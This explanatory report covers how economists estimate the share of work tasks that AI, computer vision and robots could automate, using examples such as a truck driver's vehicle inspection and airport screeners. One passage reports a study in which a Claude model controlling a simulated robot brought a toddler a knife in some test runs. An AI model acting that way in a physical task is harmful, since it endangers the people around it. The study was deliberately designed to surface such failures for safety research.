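# Estimating how much of a work task AI can take over: splitting tasks into automatable and non-automatable shares

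## What is split, and what the split is used for

Estimates of how much human work AI can take over often rest on the fraction of a task that a given technology could perform. For example, a light truck driver inspecting the vehicle looks at the tyres, lights, oil level and washer fluid. A camera with computer vision (software that recognises what is in an image) could in principle check the same things. The driver also listens to the engine and presses the tyres to feel whether they are soft, and computer vision can do neither. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this inspection as a worked example. It gives looking eight points of importance out of ten, and listening and touching one point each, then treats the points as shares of working time. On that reading, computer vision could technically take over 80% of the inspection, and the driver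 would still do the other 20%.

The 80% is the automatable share of the task, written δ, and the remaining 1 − δ is the non-automatable share. Both shares depend on the technology as well as the task. If the system had a microphone, for example, some of the listening might become automatable. When the technology is computer vision, δ is also the task's vision share.

Few tasks divide as neatly as a tyre check. Casino managers, another case in Li and colleagues, walk among the gaming tables to see that dealers follow the house rules and players do not cheat. Cameras can pick up odd hand movements or an abnormal run of winnings, but not a whispered tip or a code word in conversation, which a manager listens for while watching the cards.

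### Work as a bundle of tasks

In the task-based approach, economists break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. Li and colleagues trace the approach to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which built on earlier work by the economist Joseph Zeira (1998). Autor and colleagues wanted to know why demand for educated workers had risen as computers spread. They took what they called a "machine's-eye" view, in which work is a series of tasks such as moving an object or performing a calculation. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down.

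Their model puts the idea in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work. Computer capital adds to routine labour, so as computers get cheaper they replace people doing routine tasks. Nonroutine labour has no such substitute, and it becomes more productive as the routine input grows.

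This scheme classifies whole tasks. In 2003 the three economists put truck driving in the nonroutine manual category, where they saw little room for computers. But they added in a footnote that computers may take over the routine components of a mostly nonroutine task, as on-board computers do when they direct taxis. They also noted that cash machines had replaced much of what bank tellers did, though the machines could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. The automatable share measures how much of a task computers can take over in this way.

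To apply this across an economy, researchers need a list of tasks. Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and most current work uses its successor O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries, each a short description of something that workers in one occupation do. The truck driver's inspection is one entry, described as inspecting and maintaining "vehicle supplies and equipment", from fuel and oil to lights and brakes. It is a small part of the job, and the full list, reproduced on Virginia Career VIEW's careers page *Light Truck Drivers*, also includes loading and unloading, checking loads against shipping papers, collecting payment and keeping vehicle logs.

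Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the same work appears in several statements with different wording. School bus drivers, taxi drivers and refuse collectors, for example, each have a statement about checking the vehicle. Detailed work activities (DWAs) group such statements under a more general description, here "Inspect motor vehicles". Some papers call them "direct work activities". The database has about 2,000 DWAs, and O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* listed 23,850 links between them and the task statements in the May 2026 release, or roughly eleven tasks per activity.

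One task can also be linked to several activities, which gives researchers a first, coarse way to split it. *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, which Li and colleagues extend, gives the example of operating radiographic or ultrasound equipment and interpreting the images. O*NET links this task to two activities, operating the machine and interpreting the images, and only the second is work for computer vision. The truck driver's 80% also depends on such a split. Li and colleagues scored the activity "Inspect motor vehicles", but the O*NET sentence covers maintaining the vehicle as well as inspecting it. Topping up the oil, presumably part of maintaining it, gets none of the ten points, so the 80% is a share of the inspecting and would be lower for the whole sentence.

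### From a share of the task to time saved

A task's automatable share is an upper limit on the time a technology can save there. To get from the limit to a saving, Li and colleagues start from what a firm pays when people do everything:

C₀ = w × τ × Y

The wage is w, Y is the number of decisions the task calls for over some period (tyre worn or sound, oil low or sufficient), and τ is the working time that one decision takes. If the firm brings in an AI system, the cost becomes

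C₁ = [δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × w × τ × Y + κ

The substitution ratio, r, is the fraction of the automatable part's working time that the system saves. It rises with the system's accuracy and reaches 1 when the system matches a competent worker. Li and colleagues derive it from how much of the worker's uncertainty the system removes. The last term, κ, is the cost of building and running the system.

The term in square brackets is the share of the task's labour that remains. People still do a fraction 1 − r of the automatable part and all of the non-automatable part. The term simplifies to 1 − δr, so the firm saves a share δr of the task's time.

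In a 30-minute inspection with δ = 0.8 and r = 0.5, looking takes 24 minutes, and the system saves half of that. The driver still spends 12 minutes looking and 6 minutes listening and touching, for a total of 18 minutes. The system therefore saves 12 minutes, or 40% of the task.

In this framework, "full automation" means r = 1, where the system does all of the automatable part. In the truck driver's case, that still leaves six minutes of work for a person. Estimating how much further automation might go requires both δ and r, because tasks with different limits can have the same product. A task with δ = 0.4 and r = 1 yields the same 40% saving as the inspection, but its automatable part is already fully automated, while a more accurate system could in principle double the saving for the inspection.

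Li and colleagues make some strong assumptions. They hold wages, output and the set of tasks fixed, so δ × r measures the time freed within a task as it stands today and does not forecast job losses. They also assume that listening and touching will still take six minutes after the camera arrives, but these checks could take longer if the driver still has to walk round the van to feel the tyres. Saved time is worth paying for only when its value, δ × r × w × τ × Y, exceeds κ.

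### Four fractions, one job

Headlines about AI and work draw on at least four different fractions, which readers, and sometimes writers, confuse. An invented job shows how much these fractions can differ. In this example, a driver works 40 hours a week, spends four of them inspecting vehicles, and does nothing else that computer vision could help with. The values δ = 0.8 and r = 0.5 are unchanged.

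| Fraction | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs with any exposed task | 1 job out of 1 | 100% |
| Share of the job's time in exposed tasks | 4 of 40 hours | 10% |
| Automatable share within the exposed task | 3.2 of 4 hours | 80% |
| Share of the job's time actually saved | 1.6 of 40 hours | 4% |

All four numbers correctly describe the same week. A newspaper could report either that AI will affect every such driver or that it will save each of them an hour and 36 minutes out of 40 hours.

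The fractions also depend on different things. The 100% shows only that the driver has an exposed task, so it would be the same if the driver inspected one van a month for ten minutes. Across many jobs it is more informative, since it would drop to 50% if half the workforce had no exposed task. The 80% doesn't depend on how long the task takes either. Only the 4% depends on every input, because it is the product of 10%, 80% and the substitution ratio of 50%. The 1.6 hours saved can also be stated as either 4% of the job or 40% of the inspection.

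Published results show the same spread. Li and colleagues find that if one shared vision system served the whole US economy, firms would automate work that accounts for 99.6% of the pay for the visual parts of tasks, but under 4% of all pay.

### Why a yes-or-no label is not enough

Much of the earlier research judges only exposure, meaning whether a technology could affect a task, regardless of whether using it would pay. Svanberg and colleagues separate exposure, or whether it might be possible to build an AI model that does the task, from whether a firm would find the model more attractive than having people carry on. Their example is a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend roughly 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients, which a camera and a trained model could do. The potential saving is about $14,000 a year, while Li and colleagues put the fixed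 cost of such a system alone at about $3.5 million over five years. The task is therefore exposed, but automating it would cost the bakery far more than it saved. Bakers presumably smell and touch their ingredients as well, in which case δ is below 1 and the saving is even smaller.

Svanberg and colleagues also object that exposure measures don't separate full from partial automation, though full automation is more likely to displace workers and partial automation may make them more productive. Tasks with the same exposure label can also differ greatly in how much of them is automatable. In Li and colleagues' examples, the vision share is 100% for a zoologist classifying animals by their features, 80% for the truck driver's inspection, and about 27% (4 points out of 15) for a secondary school teacher grading work in class, where only diagrams, drawings and the like require visual classification.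 All three tasks are exposed to computer vision, so an analyst who counts every exposed task as wholly automatable would be right about the zoologist but would overstate the teacher's automatable share almost fourfold.

The label still has a use as a sieve. Svanberg and colleagues went through O*NET's nearly 20,000 tasks and kept 420 task–activity combinations where computer vision could plausibly do the work, and Li and colleagues start from the same set. There is little point in estimating a vision share for negotiating a salary. What the sieve lets through then needs a number, and an analyst who wants one that can stand for working time has several steps to take, roughly in this order:

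1. Choose the unit of work, such as an O*NET task, an activity or a combination of the two, and find the units with a visual part.
2. State the technology. A camera that checks tyres, a system that also hears the engine and a robot that can press the rubber give three different values of δ for one inspection.
3. Put a number on the automatable share of each task.
4. Decide who judges that number (workers, researchers or a language model) and test whether different judges agree.
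5. Check whether the two parts come apart in practice, so that the driver really can leave the looking to a camera.
6. Estimate r, and with it convert the automatable share into working time saved.
7. Add the task results up to occupations and the economy, with weights for time and pay.
8. Compare the outcome with what people and AI systems do in real workplaces.

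## Choosing the unit of work and finding the tasks with a visual part

Researchers have used several units of work to estimate the automatable share. The table shows the light truck driver's inspection in five of these units, with the counts that Svanberg and colleagues give for O*NET release 27.1.

| Unit | Number in O*NET | The inspection at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1,016 | Light truck driver |
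| Detailed work activity (DWA) | 2,087 | Inspect motor vehicles |
| O*NET task | 19,265 | Inspect and maintain vehicle supplies and equipment |
| Task–activity pair | over 20,000 | The inspecting in that task, without the maintaining |
| Subtask | no list exists | Is there enough washer fluid? |

Scoring occupations takes about a thousand judgements, but each one has to cover a whole job, such as everything a driver does. A subtask involving the washer fluid is specific enough to judge clearly, but someone would first have to write the list of subtasks.

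### Scoring whole occupations

The best-known estimate of automation used the occupation as its unit. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They started with 702 occupations and chose the 70 whose labels they felt surest about. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled these by hand after "eyeballing" O*NET's tasks and job descriptions. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

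They then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labels, using nine O*NET ratings of things they expected to hold automation back, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. The classifier returned a probability for each of the 702 occupations, and the 47% is the share of employment in occupations above 0.7. To test it, they trained it on half of the labels and compared its output with the other half, over 100 random splits. It averaged 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. So the labels follow the nine ratings fairly consistently, but they could still be consistently wrong, because the classifier was only tested against the same group's labels.

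The classifier also contradicted some of those labels. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of restaurant servers. Frey and Osborne had labelled the job as not automatable, but the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being automatable. They treated their labels as noisy and expected the classifier to correct mistakes. However, servers were among the 70 occupations they had felt surest about, so it is hard to see the 94% as a correction.

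Frey and Osborne also acknowledge that a probability that a whole occupation is automatable leaves out technology that takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others. If a camera did all the looking in the truck driver's inspection, the driver would still have to load and drive the van, and the occupation would still get a 0.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn kept the scores and the 70% threshold but scored each worker's job instead of each occupation. They used PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills that also asks people what they do at work. They matched the existing scores to US respondents by occupation, estimated how the scores varied with respondents' tasks and other characteristics, and used the results to predict a new score for each person. Only 9% of US workers scored 70% or higher. Bookkeeping and accounting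 clerks show why tasks might matter so much. The occupation scores 98%, but only 24% of its workers do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, an occupation that scores 92%, the figure is 4%.

Several things besides the unit of work changed between the 47% estimate and the 9% estimate, though Arntz and colleagues largely attribute the drop to the finer unit. Their model includes gender, education, income, sector and firm size as well as tasks. The survey has only broad occupation codes, so each respondent started with several candidate scores, which an algorithm weighted by how well they fitted. A regression's predictions also cluster more closely around the average than the scores that went into it, which by itself moves jobs below a high threshold. Most jobs were near one end of the scale or the other in the original scores, but are closer to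 the middle in the new ones. A job that falls from 90% to 65% is no longer counted, though most people would still call it fairly automatable. Both estimates count whole jobs above a threshold, so neither is an automatable share in this report's sense.

Could the occupation scores still yield task scores, if someone worked backwards? Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, tried this. A score of 87%, they pointed out, could mean that computers can do most of every task, or that they can do most of the tasks in full and the others not at all. They first estimated each task's share of working time from O*NET's data on how often workers do it. They then required the task scores to average out to the occupation's score:

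Σ p_k × s_k ≈ p_job

Here p_k is the score of task k, between 0 and 1, s_k is its share of the job's time, and p_job is the occupation's score. Many sets of task scores satisfy the formula, so a linear program (a standard method of optimisation under constraints) finds the set in which the scores of tasks that O*NET lists as related differ least.

Nearly every task scored 0 or 1. Brandes and Wattenhofer welcome this because a yes or no is easier to argue with, but they describe it as a side effect of the method, so it isn't evidence that real tasks are all or nothing. Some of the results for judges, whose occupation score is 40%, are odd. Writing decisions on cases gets a 1, while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them gets a 0. It is hard to think of a technology that could do all of one and none of the other.

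The occupation scores cause part of the trouble. Computer programmers score 48% and developers of software applications 4%, although the jobs share many related tasks, so the program has to give similar tasks scores at opposite ends of the scale to match both totals. Brandes and Wattenhofer also tried leaving out one job at a time and scoring its tasks from related tasks in other jobs. The score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, and they prefer the lower figure.

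More fundamentally, the equation treats a probability as a share. Frey and Osborne called an occupation automatable only if all of its tasks were, so the 40% for judges is the chance that computers could do everything a judge does. A single task that computers certainly could not do would reduce that chance to zero, yet the linear program's solution gives judges nine tasks with a score of 0. An analyst who wants task shares therefore has to score units smaller than an occupation from the start.

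### Pairing a task with an activity

Svanberg and colleagues found O*NET's tasks too broad to use as the unit of work. For example, one task includes both operating ultrasound equipment and interpreting the images. An analyst who marks the whole task as visual also counts handling the equipment as work for computer vision.

Scoring activities without their tasks would separate operating from interpreting, but it would ignore the setting in which the work is done. The activity "Locate suspicious objects or vehicles" applies both to airport screeners looking for bags pictured in printouts and to prison staff searching cells for contraband. Svanberg and colleagues count the screeners' work as a vision task and leave out the cell search. Staff who search a cell by hand already see what is there, so a camera would save no work.

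They therefore used each combination of a task and an activity as their unit. The split is still rough because when a task has two activities, each gets half of the task's weight, so interpreting the ultrasound images counts as half of the work however long the scan takes.

### From 19,265 tasks to 420

Svanberg and colleagues would have preferred to reuse someone else's list of vision tasks. The closest candidate was a 2018 dataset in which Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had rated work for its suitability for machine learning, with an indicator for whether a system could do it from image data. But the high scorers on that indicator included "Analyze market conditions or trends" and "Dispose of biomedical waste in accordance with standards". Market analysts do look at charts, and people handling waste do need to see it, which may be how these got high scores, but neither has an obvious use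 for computer vision. Other datasets covered only language tasks, did not easily separate vision from other kinds of AI, or rated workers' abilities instead of their tasks. The team therefore made its own list by hand, in three steps:

1. From the 2,087 activities, they picked 190 that computer vision might replace in some way, such as "Inspect items for damage or defects" and "Assess skin or hair conditions".
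2. They pulled out every O*NET task linked to one of the 190, which gave 1,922 task–activity pairs.
3. They reviewed the 1,922 pairs by hand and kept 420, of which 414 occur in US non-farm businesses.

About 9% of the activities remained after the first step, and 22% of the pairs remained after the last. Some O*NET tasks have no activity attached, and the team treated each of these as a single unit. One of them, "Examine trays to ensure that they contain required items", is among their examples of vision tasks. A filter on activities could not have found it, so the team must have selected it another way.

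The rule for including a pair was generous. If Svanberg and colleagues could see a use for image recognition, the pair counted as a vision task, even if vision would cover only part of the work. They were stricter about exclusions:

- They left out piloting aircraft and driving, because a vision system would need very complex machinery around it.
- They left out work that needs new criteria each time. A costume attendant, for example, checks how the costumes look under stage lights once per production.
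- They left out work that a cheaper technology could do, such as reading gauges that could send their values digitally.
- They left out looking that comes free with the rest of the work, as in the cell search.

Because of these exclusions, the 420 tasks are best understood as a list of places where somebody might sensibly install a camera today, which is smaller than everything computer vision could technically do. The list leaves out watching the road, which is probably the most visual part of a truck driver's job. The rules about costumes and gauges are based on whether computer vision would be worth using, which is partly an economic question, although the filter was meant to test only whether a system might be possible. Custom also affected the selection. Diagnosing fractures from X-rays has two activities, analysing medical data and diagnosing conditions, and the team kept only the first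 because they assumed a health professional would still make the official diagnosis.

Li and colleagues reuse the 420 tasks, but their counts don't match the earlier paper's. For the same release of O*NET, they report 18,796 tasks and 73,308 activities, while the earlier paper reports 19,265 tasks and 2,087 activities. They also say that 461 tasks were surveyed and that 420 remained after they excluded occupations with incomplete employment or wage data. The three steps above are a better starting point for rebuilding the set.

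### Judging work from one sentence

These selections all rely on short descriptions that other people wrote for other purposes. The O*NET data first came from labour market analysts and has since been updated through surveys of workers and occupational experts. Frey and Osborne note that nobody gathered it to measure automatability. They cite the economist Alan Blinder, who looked at attempts to use O*NET data to rank occupations by how easily firms could move them abroad. He found that these rankings put lawyers and judges near the top and classed data entry keyers and telephone operators as virtually impossible to move. Brandes and Wattenhofer found that the data on how often workers do each task was consistent within a job but sometimes seemed contradictory between similar jobs.

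The wording of tasks can also cause problems, as it does for airport security screeners. Li and colleagues estimate that vision systems shared across an industry would do 24% of screeners' work, measured by time, the highest figure they report for any occupation. Eight tasks make up that 24%, and several are plainly visual, such as looking at X-ray images of carry-on bags. But one is "Record information about any baggage that sets off alarms in monitoring equipment". A machine has already picked out the bag before the screener starts this task, so what remains is mostly record-keeping. A camera could read the luggage tag or note the bag's colour, but the rest seems better suited to a form or a database. The published results nevertheless have computer vision taking over practically all of this task.

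Two more of the eight tasks combine looking at bags with moving them. In one, screeners send checked bags through automated machines and set aside the ones the machines flag, so a machine already does the detecting and the screener does the handling. In the other, screeners find the bags pictured in printouts and set them aside, and only matching the bags to the pictures is visual. In the results, computer vision again does practically all of both tasks.

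Together with the record-keeping, these tasks supply about 10 of the 24 percentage points. If we leave out the record-keeping and the machine-fed bags, and count half of the printout task, the screeners' figure falls to about 16%, just below the 17% that Li and colleagues give for gambling surveillance officers, whose tasks may need the same correction. This correction is rough, but it shows how much a few doubtful sentences can matter when an occupation has only eight vision tasks.

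Verbs are another source of error. Screeners also "monitor passenger flow" to keep order at the checkpoint. A camera can measure a queue, but keeping order presumably includes talking to passengers and sending them to another lane. "Inspect" is just as vague, since inspecting a suitcase for tampering could mean looking at the lock or tugging at the zip. A rater cannot tell from the verb alone which senses the worker uses, or whether the worker also has to act on what they find.

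The sentence describing a task often also lacks the context needed to judge how hard the task would be for a vision system. The description of the tray check, for example, leaves out how many items there are and how often they change. Checking that every tray holds the same ten items is easy for a vision system, but if the contents change with every order, the system also needs the order and may have to recognise many more items.

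Even a clear sentence can cover different work in different places. Svanberg and colleagues say they don't know whether tasks are similar enough across firms for one system to handle them. The ultrasound sentence also covers radiography, and they point out that a system for finding broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasound images. The same problem applies to bookkeeping clerks, because O*NET lists the same tasks for all of them, including the 24% who work without groups or face-to-face contact.

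### Missed tasks and units of the wrong size

Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that their first step may have thrown out real vision tasks. Several members of the team checked the final 414 tasks for feasibility, so they expect few wrong inclusions, but that check didn't cover the 1,897 activities the filter rejected. Reading the tasks under a sample of those activities would help show what was lost. At roughly eleven tasks per activity, a sample of a hundred activities would mean reading about 1,100 sentences, fewer than the team read in its last step.

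The screeners' record-keeping is arguably not a wrong inclusion, because under the team's rule a task counts if a camera has some use in it. The error comes later, if an analyst treats all the time in the task as visual. The generous rule is safe only if someone then carefully estimates the vision share of each task.

A pair can also cover more or less work than one AI system would do. In an example from Svanberg and colleagues, a doctor and a nurse both read X-rays. O*NET lists their work under separate occupations, but one system might serve both, so an analyst who budgets for two will make automation look too expensive. If one pair covers both bones and tumours, the analyst may budget for one system when the hospital needs two.

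For this reason, Li and colleagues divide tasks into subtasks, and treat the truck driver's inspection as a series of yes-or-no decisions about parts of the vehicle. This is closer to what an engineer would build. But there is no official list of subtasks, so the number depends on who counts them, and their worked example allows from 6 to 20 for this inspection. They assume a separate vision system for each subtask, so the data and training for the same van cost more than three times as much with 20 subtasks as with 6.

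## Stating which technology the automatable share refers to

The non-automatable share of a task is the part that a stated technology cannot do at a stated date. If the technology or the date changes, the share can change even if the worker's job stays the same.

Li and colleagues, for example, have computer vision track the hand movements, betting patterns and state of the game at each casino table, and leave the whispers and coded language to the casino manager.

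Other technologies would change which parts of the work can be automated. A microphone and speech-recognition software might catch a whisper, though casinos are noisy. A language model could search the transcript for phrases that recur just before large bets. Escorting a cheat to the door would take a robot. Some of the manager's work might also disappear without any machine taking it over. Managers walk between tables partly to see them, so cameras at every table would make some of the walking unnecessary.

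With the ten points that Li and colleagues use, the automatable share of the truck driver's inspection is 80% for a camera, 90% for a system that can also judge the engine by its sound, and 100% if that system also includes a robot that can press the tyres.

### One technology at a time

The simplest approach is to pick one technology and split every task by what that technology can do. Li and colleagues do this for computer vision and note that other technologies would need their own split. But "computer vision" covers several different things. To estimate costs, they trained a classifier that sorts single pictures into between 2 and 500 categories. A suspicious hand movement spans many pictures, and a run of winnings may last all evening. The classifier could recognise the cards and chips in each picture, but other software would have to keep track of them. The share assigned to computer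 vision in the casino example therefore includes work that this classifier could not do alone.

The analyst also has to decide how much surrounding equipment the definition covers. Svanberg and colleagues left driving off their list of vision tasks because a vision system would need complex machinery around it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, a definition that includes that machinery, and lists driving among the most exposed work. Both choices are reasonable, but an analyst who compares a truck driver's scores in the two studies is comparing different technologies.

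### Starting from human abilities

Another approach is to identify the human abilities a technology resembles. Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced this method in 2018 and extended it in 2021. They took a list of AI applications from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and had people rate how closely each one relates to the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as near vision or oral comprehension. O*NET also rates how much each occupation needs each ability, so they could combine the two sets of ratings into a score for every occupation.

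Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied this method to robots. They used a language model to draw up a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. The list includes grasping, moving over terrain and sensing touch. A second language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities. The exposure of an occupation is then a weighted average:

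E_o = Σ (R_a × w_oa) / Σ w_oa

Here R_a is the sum of the 16 ratings for ability a, each rescaled between 0 and 1. Manual dexterity, for example, has an R_a of 7.00 out of a possible 16, and written expression has 0.31. The weight w_oa combines the ability's importance in occupation o with the level the occupation requires.

Sartor and colleagues then standardised the results for 774 occupations, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Scores run from −2.38 to 2.11. Pile-driver operators rank first, heavy truck drivers seventh, and university teachers of foreign languages and literature last. The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 2 can't be converted into a fraction of working time. Sartor and colleagues also describe the index as an upper bound, because it leaves out cost, regulation and the limits of current robots.

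The index correlates strongly with older measures of exposure to robots. Its rank correlation is 0.79 with Michael Webb's score, which is based on the text of robot patents, and 0.77 with Anthropic's index of whether robots demonstrated today can do each physical task. Its ranking of 22 broad job families is almost the reverse of their ranking by exposure to language models, with a correlation of −0.93.

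However, this agreement may mostly reflect which jobs are physical. Sartor and colleagues tested a version of the index with no robot capabilities. They gave O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities a score of 1 and all the others 0, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the full index. Webb's patents mostly describe the programmed factory machines of past decades, while the new index is about robots that can adapt to unfamiliar objects and places. If two such different technologies produce similar rankings, we can learn little from the rankings about what a better robot would add. Removing touch sensing from the index moves the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points, though touch makes the difference between 90% and 100% in the truck driver's inspection. Removing all four manipulation capabilities moves the average by 11.6 points.

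Human abilities are also an imperfect guide because machines don't have to work the way people do. A driver presses a tyre to check whether it is soft, but a pressure sensor in the wheel can measure this without a sense of touch. The vision share has the same weakness, since Li and colleagues divide the inspection into what the driver does by looking, listening and feeling.

### Several kinds of automation at once

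*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) covers everything from payroll software to robots. The researchers used a language model to rate the exposure of 18,797 O*NET tasks from 0 to 3 in each of 124 countries, with the year fixed at 2026. Tasks rated 2 or 3 count as exposed. A rating of 2 means that technology could take over a "nontrivial share" of the core of the task at a cost that typical employers in that country would accept, and a 3 means that it could take over a large share.

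The model also picked the main way in which automation would reach the task, from five "channels":

- **Physical execution:** machines act on objects or surroundings, as in warehouse picking.
- **Rule-based workflow:** software follows fixed steps, as in payroll.
- **Planning and control:** software chooses a schedule, route or setting.
- **Inference and scoring:** software detects, classifies or forecasts something.
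- **Information transformation:** software drafts, translates or extracts content.

Computer vision has no channel of its own. A task belongs to inference and scoring if the employer wants a judgment based on the camera's images, as in detecting defects, and to physical execution if the camera guides a robot arm. The truck driver's O*NET task includes both inspecting and maintaining the van, but it can have only one channel.

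In the Atlas, the share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Rule-based workflows make up more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones, while physical execution rises from roughly 5% in low-income countries to 25% in high-income ones. The same robots and software exist whichever country is measured, so these differences come from local conditions such as wages, machinery and digital records. The Atlas therefore measures what is economically feasible in each country, whereas the automatable share measures what is technically possible.

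Garg and colleagues also compared their results with older measures for US occupations. Physical-execution exposure has a correlation of 0.72 with Webb's robot score, AI exposure has one of 0.61 with the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and overall exposure has one of only 0.45 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The last correlation is unsurprisingly the weakest, because Frey and Osborne asked in 2013 whether computers could do a whole occupation.

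### Combining technologies without counting work twice

Adding up separate shares for vision, language and robotics can be a mistake. Suppose a truck driver spends an hour loading a van and checking the load against the shipping papers. The times and judgements in this table are invented.

| Subtask | Minutes | Vision | Language | Robotics | Assigned once to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look over the boxes for damage | 12 | 12 | – | 12 | Vision |
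| Read labels and match them to the papers | 18 | 18 | 18 | – | Vision |
| Lift the boxes into the van | 15 | – | – | 15 | Robotics |
| Write to the warehouse about missing items | 9 | – | 9 | – | Language |
| Agree with staff who pays for damage | 6 | – | – | – | Nobody |
| **Total** | **60** | **30 (50%)** | **27 (45%)** | **27 (45%)** | **54 (90%)** |

The three shares add up to 140%, or 84 minutes of work in a 60-minute task. The 12 minutes spent looking for damage count twice, because the robot has cameras too. The 18 minutes spent on labels also count twice, because both a vision system and a language model that accepts images could read them. Assigning each subtask once removes these 30 minutes and leaves 54, or 90% of the hour. In general:

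combined δ = time in subtasks that at least one technology can do ÷ total time

A sum below 100% can also be wrong, and the error is harder to spot. The vision and language shares here add up to 95%, but together the two technologies cover only 39 minutes, or 65%.

The choice of which technology gets the overlapping subtasks changes the breakdown by technology but not the combined share. If the analyst assigns the labels to the language model, vision's share falls from 50% to 20% and language's rises from 15% to 45%. Any chart that divides automatable work between technologies therefore needs a stated rule for assigning overlaps.

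The opposite error is to miss work that needs two technologies together. To check the underside of a box, a system has to turn the box over and then look at it. Neither a fixed camera nor a robot without a camera can do both, so an analyst who assesses them separately would count the check as non-automatable. The robotics index has a version of this problem, because Sartor and colleagues treat the 16 capabilities as separable. Analysts can avoid this error by assessing the combined system as a technology in its own right.

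In Anthropic's study of the US economy, about 80% of working time is exposed to robots, language models or both. Robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, though mostly in limited settings, and the tasks they can do make up 34% of working hours. Language models therefore add about 46 percentage points to the robots' share, however much the two overlap. Since the 80% figure measures exposure, the automatable share is presumably lower.

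### Which year's technology?

Li and colleagues published their estimates in 2026, but their survey of workers dates from late 2023 and their wage data from 2024. They based their image classifier on a 2021 design, and the largest version has 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They assume that a firm adapts a separate classifier to each subtask.

By contrast, general models in 2026 can handle images, text and speech together. A firm could give one model a photograph of the tyres and a recording of the engine. Listening to the engine would then belong to the automatable part of the inspection, and the substitution ratio would depend on how well the model did it. Li and colleagues expect their framework to apply to such models too, but an analyst would have to estimate the shares again.

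Experiments with robots show how quickly a result can go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic had staff who were not robotics experts try to make a robot dog perform a series of tasks. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything the staff had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. For this small set of tasks, the automatable share went from roughly nothing to everything in ten months. Ilie and colleagues add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

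In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulation. In one scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not real-world rates.

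The difference between the two versions still matters for automatable shares, because raters often judge a task from a written sentence. A model that can explain how to inspect a van may misjudge what a camera shows. Neither experiment involved ordinary visual work such as judging tyre wear or reading luggage X-rays, so both are only indirect evidence about vision shares.

### When old scores stay in use

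Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, looked at what happens when researchers keep using scores after the technology has advanced. They studied the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, which many later studies rely on. These scores estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could substantially speed up.

Lund and colleagues name three limits of the scores. The scores refer to a model from early 2023, use O*NET's list of American tasks, and depend on the assumption that work divides into separate tasks. The researchers estimate that the best models have since improved by about 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. But this figure can't be used to correct the scores, because a 26% higher index score doesn't mean that models can do 26% more tasks.

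O*NET, the American task list, is hard to apply in other countries. A Danish study that used the scores could include only occupations with a clear match between the Danish and American classifications, and a British study had to rely on the assumption that American and British occupations were equivalent. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, whose labour goes into building AI systems.

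Lund and colleagues argue that these limits compound one another, though they don't measure this effect. It could arise if, for example, an analyst re-scores the American tasks with a 2026 model and applies the increase to Britain. If British workers in the same occupation do a different mix of tasks, the increase will be wrong for them, even if it is right for Americans.

Garg and colleagues provide some evidence on the geographical part. In low-income countries, 43.2% of their task–country combinations count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. These figures cover only part of the problem, because the study uses the American task list for every country. Vision shares based on O*NET have the same three limits, except that they refer to a particular kind of image classifier instead of the 2023 language model.

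### Why a narrow definition is still useful

Defining the technology as broadly as possible keeps the estimate from going out of date but makes it very hard to check. If someone says that AI could take over 80% of the truck driver's inspection, no failed trial can refute the claim, because a better model may come out next month.

Researchers could test a claim about a camera and a named classifier by photographing the tyres, lights and fluid levels of several hundred vans and comparing the system's answers with those of experienced drivers. If the photographs don't show the oil level clearly enough for anyone to judge it, checking the oil belongs in the non-automatable share for that system.

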